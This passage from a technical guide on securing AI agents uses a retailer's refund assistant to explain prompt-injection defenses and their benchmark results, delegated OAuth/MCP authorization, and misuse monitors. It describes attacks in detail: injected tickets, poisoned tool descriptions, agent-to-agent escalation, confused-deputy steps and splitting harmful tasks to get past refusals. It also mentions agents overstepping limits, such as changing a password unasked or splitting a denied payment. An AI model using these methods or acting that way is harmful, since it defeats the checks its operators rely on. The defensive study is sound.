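2. It tries the "forbid" rules, and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tries the "allow" rules, and runs the call if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

When Progent blocks a call, it can end the task, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. Progent's rules compare arguments with fixed values, so the retailer's software would have to write the right order number into the rules whenever Priya opens a ticket.

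Nobody could write rules by hand for every possible request, so Progent has a language model write them. The model writes the initial rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. But the rules may have to change later. If Lena asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in an email, nobody knows which tools the assistant needs until it opens the email. The model then proposes new rules, but the email may already have influenced it.

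Progent handles this by checking each proposal with a solver, a program that can prove whether one logical condition implies another. Let A(*P*) be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P′* the proposed policy. The solver checks whether

A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

A new policy that adds no permissions takes effect automatically. If a new policy would allow any new call, someone has to approve it. An attacker who fools the rule-writing model can therefore cause a request for more access, but the approver decides whether the agent gets it.

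### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any outside text can influence it. It splits the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
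3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the second model's answer in a variable, which the planning model can name in its program but can't read.
5. The interpreter gives each value a provenance label, which records where the value came from and who may read it. It checks the labels before each tool call.

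The program might read Colin's ticket, use the second model to check whether the customer reports a fault, look up the order on the ticket, and pay a refund if the model outputs yes. The note can't add a second lookup, so the other customer's address stays private. The note could still make the second model output yes, which would trigger the refund. But Colin could get the same result by lying about the toaster, and no check on tool calls can prevent that.

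### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, a Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), avoids the rigidity of a plan written in advance by letting the model choose each step as it goes. It uses labels to decide which steps are safe. Each piece of data has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. When the software combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people who may read every piece may read the result, much as in Bhatt and colleagues' rule.

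Costa and colleagues give two example policies:

- A tool call with real consequences may run only if everything that influenced it was trusted.
- A tool may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

With the first policy alone, the assistant would be nearly useless, because reading a ticket would make its whole conversation untrusted and block it from paying refunds. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the model can forward a ticket to Lena without reading it. If the model needs information from the ticket, it can query a second model that has no tools and must answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes or no leaves little room for an injection, so the company can write a policy that lets the first model act on the answer.

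### PACE: checking concrete effects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, make the decision immediately before a tool runs, when the software knows exactly what the call would do. PACE works in four steps:

1. It freezes the call's arguments, so that nothing can change them after the check.
2. It translates the call into concrete effects, such as a $45 payment on a particular order. This uses descriptions of the tools that the company writes in advance, and PACE refuses a call if the description is missing.
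3. It compares those effects with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request, which can limit the purpose, the resource, the arguments, the budget and the time. Text in a ticket can't create or widen these permissions.
4. It traces where the data came from. If untrusted text or a secret could reach a harmful effect, it breaks the connection, usually by blocking the call.

The last two steps can give conflicting results. A customer's complaint should influence a refund, so tracing the data may lead PACE to block a payment that Priya authorized. The version of PACE used in the experiments can still allow such a call, but the full mathematical guarantees apply only to a version that can't, so they don't cover everything the experiments tested.

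### Simpler patterns

A company that doesn't need a general-purpose agent can use a simpler design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict an agent to tasks it can do safely. CaMeL is an example of one of them, "code then execute".

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
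| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | One model has tools but can't read untrusted text; the other reads it but has no tools | Falsify a value that the first model passes on |
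| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and software runs it | Falsify a value in the program |
| Context minimization | The software turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message | Influence the query |

They recommend the action selector and context minimization for a customer-service chatbot. The retailer could use an action selector on its website, where most customers want a tracking link or the returns page. Map-reduce would suit a weekly count of faulty kettles, because each malicious ticket could change the total by only one.

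### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank account and a travel service. The agent gets 97 ordinary tasks and working tools, so a payment changes a simulated balance. Each of the benchmark's 629 test cases pairs a task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. Researchers measure the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

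Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every new permission in this test to simulate a careless user, so the solver did not contribute to the reduction. Most of the reduction came from the initial rules, which cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Providers usually charge by the token, so the model would cost nearly three times as much to run.

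For FIDES, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded. The policies also stopped a lot of legitimate work, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
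| Office suite | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every category except travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

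The zero result is also easier to achieve in a benchmark than in an office. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, but the retailer would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

PACE's results cover eight benchmarks and three newer models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. In AgentDojo's worst group of attacks, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 100% to 8.1%. The weakest result was on reinforced attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, where the success rate against the same model fell only from 50.5% to 30.8%.

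Li, Wang and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, and some did much worse than in their developers' tests. CaMeL let through 36.1% of the worst group of AgentDojo attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna. On the PASB benchmark, Progent reduced attack success against a Qwen model only from 85% to 80%. The studies may have set up the systems differently or counted different outcomes as attacks, so their scores don't give a reliable ranking. PACE needed policies and tool descriptions written for each benchmark, and a company would have to write its own.

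### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

AgentDojo favors systems that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions from outsiders, so a defense can score well by ignoring all outside instructions. Real websites contain many useful instructions, such as a request to log in before checkout.

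Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
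| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL is perfectly secure here but completes no tasks, because its program can't include steps that become apparent only later. Progent can change its rules, but the model that writes them had trouble choosing among more tools, and its errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. Like CaMeL, DRIFT plans ahead, but it uses a model to decide which departures from the plan to permit. Three of AgentDyn's authors helped create DRIFT.

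Because agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, Li, Wen and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This made the test harsher than it would be for a company's assistant that is allowed to ask.

On AgentDyn, the Qwen agent completed 60.5% of tasks with PACE and 63.4% without any defense. But on a smaller selection of AgentDyn cases, which Li, Wang and colleagues used to test PACE's components, the completion rate fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The size of the drop depends on the mix of tasks, so the retailer should measure it on its own tickets.

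### Adaptive tests

The AgentDojo results above come from attacks written in advance. Many model-level defenses looked strong on such tests until attackers adapted. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported an adaptive test of Progent, run entirely on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They tried to get the rule-writing model to permit a malicious action by presenting it as a routine step with prior approval.

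| Environment | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was less successful than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The office suite doesn't test Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defense. Without that suite, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

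This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers one weak model, one handwritten attack template and eight user tasks in each environment. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under the standard attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The company behind the study uses the same general approach in its own security tools.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with a stronger attacker. A language model writes an injection, is told only whether it worked, and tries to improve it over six rounds. For agents based on GPT-4o-mini, this raised attack success from 0% to 28.0% against a filter called PIGuard, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT. It did not raise attack success against Progent, where 7.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced task completion the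 most on four of the five main models.

The same study found that vague requests are more dangerous. With no defense, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and between 43% and 64% of the time when the user named the action. Much of this difference remained with filters, while Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. "Deal with this ticket" is also vague, but the retailer's policy makes it more specific by having Priya mark the ticket for a refund.

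PACE's developers ran a smaller search on 30 cases in which the attacker wanted something the user had not authorized. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defense and in none with PACE, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a success rate of several percent. None of these tests establishes what happens when an attacker stays within the permissions a task requires, as in the attack involving Colin's refund.

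### Asking a person

The policy sends some calls to a person instead of allowing or denying them. The person's approval has to cover one exact call. Suppose Lena approves a $300 refund, and the software records only that the ticket has a supervisor's approval. Text in the ticket could then lead the model to change the amount or the order before the payment runs. A safer process is:

1. The software stores the proposed tool, order number, amount and recipient.
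2. It shows Lena these values along with the order record. It does not rely on the model's description of them, which the ticket may have influenced.
3. If she approves, it records her user ID with the stored values.
4. It runs the stored call once, and cancels it if the order has changed in the meantime.

PACE freezes arguments in a similar way and cancels a call if the relevant records have changed since the check. It does not include single-use approvals, which prevent a second payment after a crash or retry, so companies have to add them.

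Human approval helps less the more often people agree to requests they should refuse. In tests on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when Progent accepted every new permission, and 0% when a careful reviewer examined each one. That reviewer would never let an agent send money to arbitrary recipients. Busy staff would presumably fall between these extremes, but the experiment doesn't show where.

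People who see too many requests stop reading them. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about tired reviewers approving unsafe actions.

The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes added permissions and needed approval, because the solver could accept the rest. Suppose ten of the retailer's 10,000 monthly tickets are malicious. If the assistant asked for approval on every ticket, staff would see 999 harmless requests for each malicious one. If the policy settled the routine cases and staff reviewed only 200 legitimate exceptions and the ten attacks, about one request in 21 would be malicious, so staff would have a reason to read them.

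### What these checks miss

Checks on tool calls don't protect people from misleading answers. Colin's note could lead the assistant to tell Priya that a technician has confirmed the fault. No tool call is involved, and Priya might then approve the refund herself. CaMeL explicitly excludes this kind of harm from its scope, and Progent doesn't address it either. In FIDES, an injection can cause a summary to be empty even though the plan and the recipient are correct. The approval screen should therefore show where each fact came from, so that Priya can see that the "technician's report" is part of Colin's ticket.

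Information can also leak through side channels, which reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose the assistant emails a customer immediately unless a supervisor has flagged the account for suspected fraud. A customer who gets no email can guess that the account was flagged. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which worked by triggering an error. FIDES controls direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Blocking every such inference would prevent the agent from doing much after it read something confidential.

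Wrong or missing labels cause trouble. These systems generally trust what the user types, so if Priya pastes a ticket into her message, Colin's words get her level of trust. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted is safer. It would break some legitimate tasks, but someone would notice and add the missing label.

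A policy can also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when writing Progent's rules by hand, and that malicious tool results may lead to updates that loosen them. The solver catches every loosening, but it can't determine whether the original rules were right or whether a new permission is justified. In another benchmark, most attacks that got past rules written by the model used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people stopped all of them. The support assistant has only a few tools, so the retailer should write its policy by hand and have a second person review it.

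### Limits without an attacker

Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread a request or make unnecessary tool calls even when all its data is trustworthy. In one of their banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. FIDES allowed this because the agent had read only trusted data. Limits on actions, such as the retailer's $50 cap on refunds, are therefore still needed alongside labels.

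A model may also try to work around a restriction when no attacker is involved, so what the software does after denying a call matters. Progent's default error message tells the model to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. This helps an agent recover from a harmless mistake, and it is safe if the policy covers every route to the forbidden result. If the policy has a gap, the message encourages the model to look for it. For example, a model that can't pay a $90 refund might try two payments of $45, each within the $50 limit. The retailer should count all refunds on an order toward that limit, and the assistant should stop after a denied payment and return the ticket to Priya.

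## Passing permissions along a chain of services and agents

The retailer's refund policy works because its software can match each tool call to the session that produced it. This becomes harder when the assistant hands work to another program. Suppose the retailer adds a billing agent that calculates partial refunds and sends instructions to an outside payment service. Finance managers also use the agent, so its service account can refund up to $2,000. Priya's limit is still $50.

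When she asks the assistant to refund the broken $30 kettle, the request makes three hops:

| Hop | Identity presented | Rights that travel with it | What the receiver can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya to the assistant | Priya's login | Her tickets, order lookups, email, refunds up to $50 | Her role and her open tickets |
| Assistant to the billing agent | The assistant's service account, and perhaps Priya | Depends on the arrangement | That the assistant sent the request, and Priya's role only if proof of her identity comes with it |
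| Billing agent to the payment service | The billing agent's service account, and perhaps Priya | Depends on the arrangement | Only what the credential contains |

The payment service moves the money but has the least information about Priya, because it is run by an outside company that can't look her up in the retailer's staff directory.

### Three ways to pass on Priya's authority

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account. The billing agent uses its own credential for every department's refunds, so the payment service applies the $2,000 limit to all of them. If a lost decimal point turns a $13.00 partial refund into $1,300, the payment service allows it because it is under the limit. The assistant could add text saying the request comes from Priya, but an agent that has read a malicious ticket could just as easily write that it comes from a finance manager.

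The retailer could instead forward Priya's own token, the temporary credential she received when she logged in. The payment service could then apply her $50 limit. But the token also lets its holder open her tickets and email customers, so anyone who breaks into the payment service could do both until the token expires. The logs would also record the agents' actions as Priya's. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people already commonly give agents their own credentials, which makes it hard to establish who did what.

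Under token exchange, each program trades the token it received for a new one that is valid only for the next program in the chain. The payment service gets a token that names Priya and the billing agent, allows one refund of up to $30 on the kettle order, and expires after a minute.

| | Shared account | Forwarded token | Exchanged token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest refund the payment service would accept | $2,000 | $50 | $30 |
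| Requester it can identify | Billing agent | Priya | Priya, with the billing agent acting for her |
| What else a thief could do with the credential | Refund any department's orders | Read tickets and orders, email customers | Nothing |
| How long it works | Until someone replaces it | Perhaps an eight-hour shift | One minute |

Token exchange is the safest of the three but takes the most work. Every hop requires another request to the server that issues tokens, and refunds stop if that server goes down.

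### Rights may shrink along a chain but never grow

The general rule is that a program may pass on the authority it received, or part of it, but never more. Let R₀ be the original requester's permissions, Aₖ the permissions of the *k*th program in the chain, and Tₖ the permissions its part of the task requires. The permissions that reach each program are

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ ∩ Aₖ ∩ Tₖ

Each set of permissions is contained in the one before it. For refunds, the final limit is therefore the smallest one in the chain. Priya may refund $50, the assistant $50 and the billing agent $2,000, but the kettle refund requires only $30, so the final limit is $30. The shared account breaks this rule at the last hop by raising the limit from $50 to $2,000.

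A larger refund is possible only if someone with more authority approves it. If a $300 mixer arrives broken, Priya's chain can't refund it, but her supervisor Lena can approve that specific refund. The approval starts a new chain from Lena's $500 limit, and the log records both women.

The formula applies to one token at a time. If the billing agent splits the kettle refund between two helper agents and gives each a $30 token, they could pay out $60 in total. The payment service therefore has to count refunds by order as well as by token. In PACE, Li and colleagues' tool-call checker, each grant of authority includes a budget and a limit on how many times programs may pass it on.

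### How token exchange works

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program access a service for a user without learning the user's password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, which lists permissions called scopes. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends this to chains of services and is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

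Suppose the payment service trusts the retailer's authorization server. The last hop of the kettle refund then works as follows:

1. The assistant calls the billing agent with a token that represents Priya and is valid only at the billing agent.
2. The billing agent sends this "subject token" to the authorization server, with an "actor token" that proves its own identity. It names the payment service as the target and asks for permission to pay a refund.
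3. The authorization server checks both tokens against its policy. Priya's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names a program allowed to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token for the payment service. The token in the standard's main example lasts 60 seconds.
5. The payment service checks the new token and pays the refund.

This is delegation because the actor token lets the payment service detect that the billing agent is acting for Priya. Without that token, it would be impersonation, and the payment service couldn't distinguish the billing agent from Priya.

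A delegated token can also list earlier programs in the chain, such as the assistant, but the standard forbids the receiving service from using that history to decide access. The service may consider only Priya, the current actor and the token's other main fields. If the retailer wants a lower limit for requests that passed through an agent that reads customers' tickets, the authorization server has to apply that limit when it issues the token.

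The standard leaves several other decisions to the retailer. It allows narrower tokens but doesn't require them, so a badly configured server could exchange a $50 token for a $2,000 one. A request for three scopes at four services covers all 12 combinations, which is a reason to request one service at a time. If the server doesn't check who is making the request, a thief can exchange one stolen token for several others. Canceling Priya's login doesn't automatically cancel tokens that programs have already obtained from it, so short token lifetimes matter.

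Ordinary scopes are also too coarse for this example. A scope is a short label such as "refund", which doesn't identify the kettle order or the $30 limit. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry more detailed permissions.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, a fourfold increase this year.

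If the retailer offers the billing agent as an MCP server, the assistant's software is the client. These are the current rules for servers reached over the web, from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the client to the right authorization server.
2. The client requests a token and names the MCP server where it will use it.
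3. The user approves the access, and the authorization server issues the token.
4. The client sends the token with every request. The MCP server must verify that the token was meant for it and reject any other.
5. If the task needs more permissions, the server replies with a list of what is missing, and the client can request a new token.

The last step doesn't break the rule against growing rights, because the client has to return to the authorization server. But MCP's guidance is for clients to request their earlier permissions again along with the new ones. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for long-running tasks. It also means an agent that works all day can end up with every permission it has needed since morning. The retailer could prevent this by starting each ticket with a fresh token.

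MCP also bars a server from forwarding the client's token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can let clients bypass limits, such as request caps, that depend on which service a token is for, and can make the receiving service's logs show the wrong source. It also warns that if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

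The ban doesn't specify how the billing agent should prove that it is acting for Priya. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) reported that companies were improvising and that a proposal to add explicit support for token exchange was still open. The July rules require a separate token but don't list token exchange among their standards.

A server can also use separate tokens and still become a confused deputy. Suppose the billing agent connects to the payment service under one fixed identity, whichever client is calling. MCP's documentation describes how an attacker could exploit this:

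1. Priya approves the connection once, and the payment service stores a cookie in her browser to remember her approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the billing agent and gets Priya to click a link.
3. The payment service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
4. The billing agent sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and acts as Priya.

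The billing agent should therefore get Priya's approval for each new client before it contacts the payment service.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a vendor's claim to "support MCP" doesn't show that its server checks anyone's permissions. The rules above also don't cover servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the client. Those servers get their credentials from the computer's environment.

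### Standards for agent identity

The retailer can use short-lived, narrow tokens now, but standards for identifying agents are less mature. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February by NIST researcher Booth and colleagues, raises the open questions of how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how a company can connect that action to the person who authorized it. The proposed project covers agents inside companies but not untrusted agents from elsewhere.

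The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from the NCCoE, the NIST center in charge, announces a summary of those comments and invites more. (The center now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The center still plans to develop a draft project description. NIST has also begun to publish design principles, starting with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

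*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft at the IETF, proposes a consistent way to record who is acting for whom, which current tokens can leave unclear. Each token would separately identify the registered application, the person who gave permission and the agent using that permission. The April version of the draft expired on November 1.

| Organization | Work | Status |
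| --- | --- | --- |
| IETF | OAuth Token Exchange | Published standard |
| IETF | OAuth 2.1, the basis of MCP authorization | Draft, as cited in MCP's July rules |
| IETF | OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Individual draft; April version expired |
| IETF | Transaction Tokens, which carry the context of a request through a chain | In development as of August |
| IETF | Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, for proving a user's identity to another company's authorization server | In development as of August |
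| OpenID Foundation | AuthZEN Authorization API, for asking a separate policy service whether to allow an action | Published specification |
| NIST | Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final since September |
| NIST | Agent identity project | Planning; concept paper is a draft |

NIST (2026) finalized the token guidelines on September 15. They are probably more useful to the retailer this year than any of the drafts, because a thief can misuse an agent's token no matter how clearly it identifies the agent.

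### Output that the next program runs

Tokens control what a program may do, but the data it receives can still cause harm. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term "improper output handling" for passing a model's output to another program without adequate checks. The danger depends on what the receiving program does with the output:

| Output used as | What can go wrong | Safer handling |
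| --- | --- | --- |
| Database query | It reads or deletes records the user can't access | Run it under the user's own database role |
| Program code | It reads files or sends data with the server's permissions | Run it in an isolated environment without credentials or network access |
| Web markup | It runs a script or contacts an outside address from the reader's browser | Show it as plain text, and allow only approved links and images |

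Suppose the assistant writes ticket summaries for a dashboard that Lena uses to approve refunds. If Colin's ticket causes the assistant to include a script in its summary, and the dashboard renders the summary as HTML, the script runs in Lena's browser while she is logged in. It could then try to approve a $500 refund using Lena's permissions, even though Colin has no refund permissions and neither Lena nor the assistant granted him any.

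In EchoLeak, a documented case involving web markup, a web address in Copilot's answer carried company data to the attacker. The US National Vulnerability Database records a case involving model-written code in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. In versions up to 0.0.131, LangChain's math feature ran Python code that the model had written, so an attacker could use a prompt to run arbitrary code. A calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic would have done the same job with much less risk.

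### When one agent persuades another

An agent with few permissions can sometimes get around its limits by asking an agent with more permissions to act for it. If the assistant reads Colin's ticket and then asks the billing agent for a $400 refund, the billing agent receives what looks like an ordinary request from another agent. The request may arrive as a user message, which ranks higher in the instruction hierarchy than the ticket did.

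AppOmni, a security company, documented this problem in ServiceNow's workplace software in November 2025. By default, the software's agents could find and recruit one another. A low-ranking employee could hide instructions in a record and wait for a more senior colleague to have a harmless agent process the record. That agent would then recruit a more powerful one, which could copy or change other records. ServiceNow considered the behavior intended and clarified its documentation.

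The agents in that case used the senior colleague's permissions, so a rule that only capped agents' rights at the user's would have allowed the attack. The task term in the formula, Tₖ, would help. Sorting a record into a category doesn't require permission to change other records, so the software should never have passed that permission on.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often such attacks work. It tested systems in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialized agents, such as one that reads web pages and one that runs code. With agents based on GPT-4o, malicious web content got the system to run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted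 ordinary prompt injection or refused to take harmful actions.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist injection much better, so I expect lower rates today. The study is more useful as a warning against testing agents only separately. A retailer could test the assistant and the billing agent that way, find both safe, and still have an unsafe pair. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call this property "non-compositional" and argue that it applies to systems of agents in general. They also warn that agents can hide information in harmless-looking messages, so a complete record of their messages may not reveal that they were working together.

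### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's provider wrote. The description goes into the same stream of text as the user's request, so a malicious provider can use it for prompt injection. The agent may follow the injected instructions even if it never calls the tool.

Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* cites a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server they controlled. The second server offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description after the user had approved it. The new description led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker through the trusted server. The agent could use both servers' permissions, although each server had only its own.

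The retailer should review tools before installing them, but a review can't guarantee that they are safe. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool whose code emails whatever text the model supplies. A safe description has the model fill in a fixed template, while a malicious one has it copy a password into the message. The code is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to rely on the description, which an attacker can try to word so that the reviewer misses the problem.

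They prove a limited version of this point. If a review gives the same verdict on a safe tool and a leaking one, a reviewer who must never approve a leak can't exempt either tool from runtime checks. Reviews that distinguish the two remain useful. The retailer should also save a copy of every tool description it approves and block any tool whose description changes, which would have stopped the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration.

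### Connecting steps safely

These failures share a cause, which is that one program trusts another's output because of where it came from. A safer way for the billing agent to handle a refund request is:

1. **Identify the original requester.** Get Priya's identity from the verified token, and ignore any names in the message.
2. **Treat the message as untrusted.** The assistant has read a customer's ticket, so its request may contain the customer's instructions.
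3. **Validate the form.** Accept only an order number, an amount, a reason from a fixed list and, if the refund needed approval, an approval number. Reject anything else, including free text.
4. **Recheck permission.** Compare the request with Priya's current limit, the order record and any stored approval.
5. **Narrow the authority.** Exchange the token for one that covers only this refund at the payment service.
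6. **Record the chain.** Log Priya, both agents, the exact values and the decision under one request number.

The payment service should then repeat the checks it can make, such as whether the token covers the amount.

Suppose Colin's ticket leads the assistant to request $400 and attach the number of an approval that Lena gave for a different order. The request passes the third step because the amount and approval number have the right form, but it fails the fourth because the stored approval doesn't match the order. MCP's documentation similarly advises servers to check that the reference numbers they use to track carts and workflows belong to the verified user, since a caller may know a number without being allowed to use it.

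The third step is hardest to apply when agents need to exchange ordinary prose. If the billing agent has to judge whether a customer's explanation justifies a partial refund, no fixed list will cover every explanation. As in the dual-model pattern, a separate agent without access to the payment service can read the explanation and return only an amount. Colin may still persuade that agent to suggest $45, but the suggestion has to pass the same checks as any other refund, including whether Priya marked the ticket.

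## Detecting misuse spread over many requests and accounts

The checks on the billing agent would stop a $400 refund with the wrong approval number, but not a split task, such as when a support worker gives a friend eight $50 refunds, each on a different order and ticket.

Permissions apply to single requests, but the harm here comes from many requests combined. If the refund limit were lowered to $25, the worker would just issue sixteen refunds, and Priya would need a supervisor to approve every refund for a broken kettle.

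The order system can keep a running total of refunds. If it requires a supervisor's approval once refunds to one customer exceed $100 in 30 days, it stops the worker at the third refund. Text is harder to track because it can't be added up in the same way. Suppose a tutoring service lets its assistant give advice and examples but forbids it to write homework essays. A student asks for an outline in one chat, an opening paragraph in the next, and so on until five chats have produced an essay. Another student who only wants help with a weak opening could send the same second request.

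Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a split task formally. Let *h* be the forbidden goal and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ the requests. Then

*q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*, but *q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*

In words, no request achieves the goal alone, but all of them together do.

### How much splitting helps an attacker

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) was an early demonstration of this kind of misuse with language models. In some tests, a person divided a harmful task between models. In others, a weak model wrote harmless-looking tasks for a stronger one, then used the solutions to complete the original task. The combinations produced vulnerable code, manipulative tweets and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone. Jones et al. conclude that even a perfectly aligned model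 can contribute to misuse without producing a malicious output, so training models to refuse can't solve the whole problem.

Splitting still works on many newer models. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) divided two harmful projects into parts and gave them to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained every part, 26% when the parts came one at a time in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the project's components, so these figures overstate how often an attacker would get a finished product. Splitting made little difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

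### Reading the whole conversation

The simplest countermeasure is a monitor, a separate model that scores how suspicious a conversation is, which reads everything so far instead of one message. Pramod and colleagues tested several designs on 582 split tasks, with a median of seven requests each, and 583 harmless counterparts. They also tested the monitors on prompt injections. These are the results when the monitor, a Gemma 4 model, could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations:

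| What the monitor judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged at the right time | Injections flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The combined intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable setting |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Passages that another model call quotes from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

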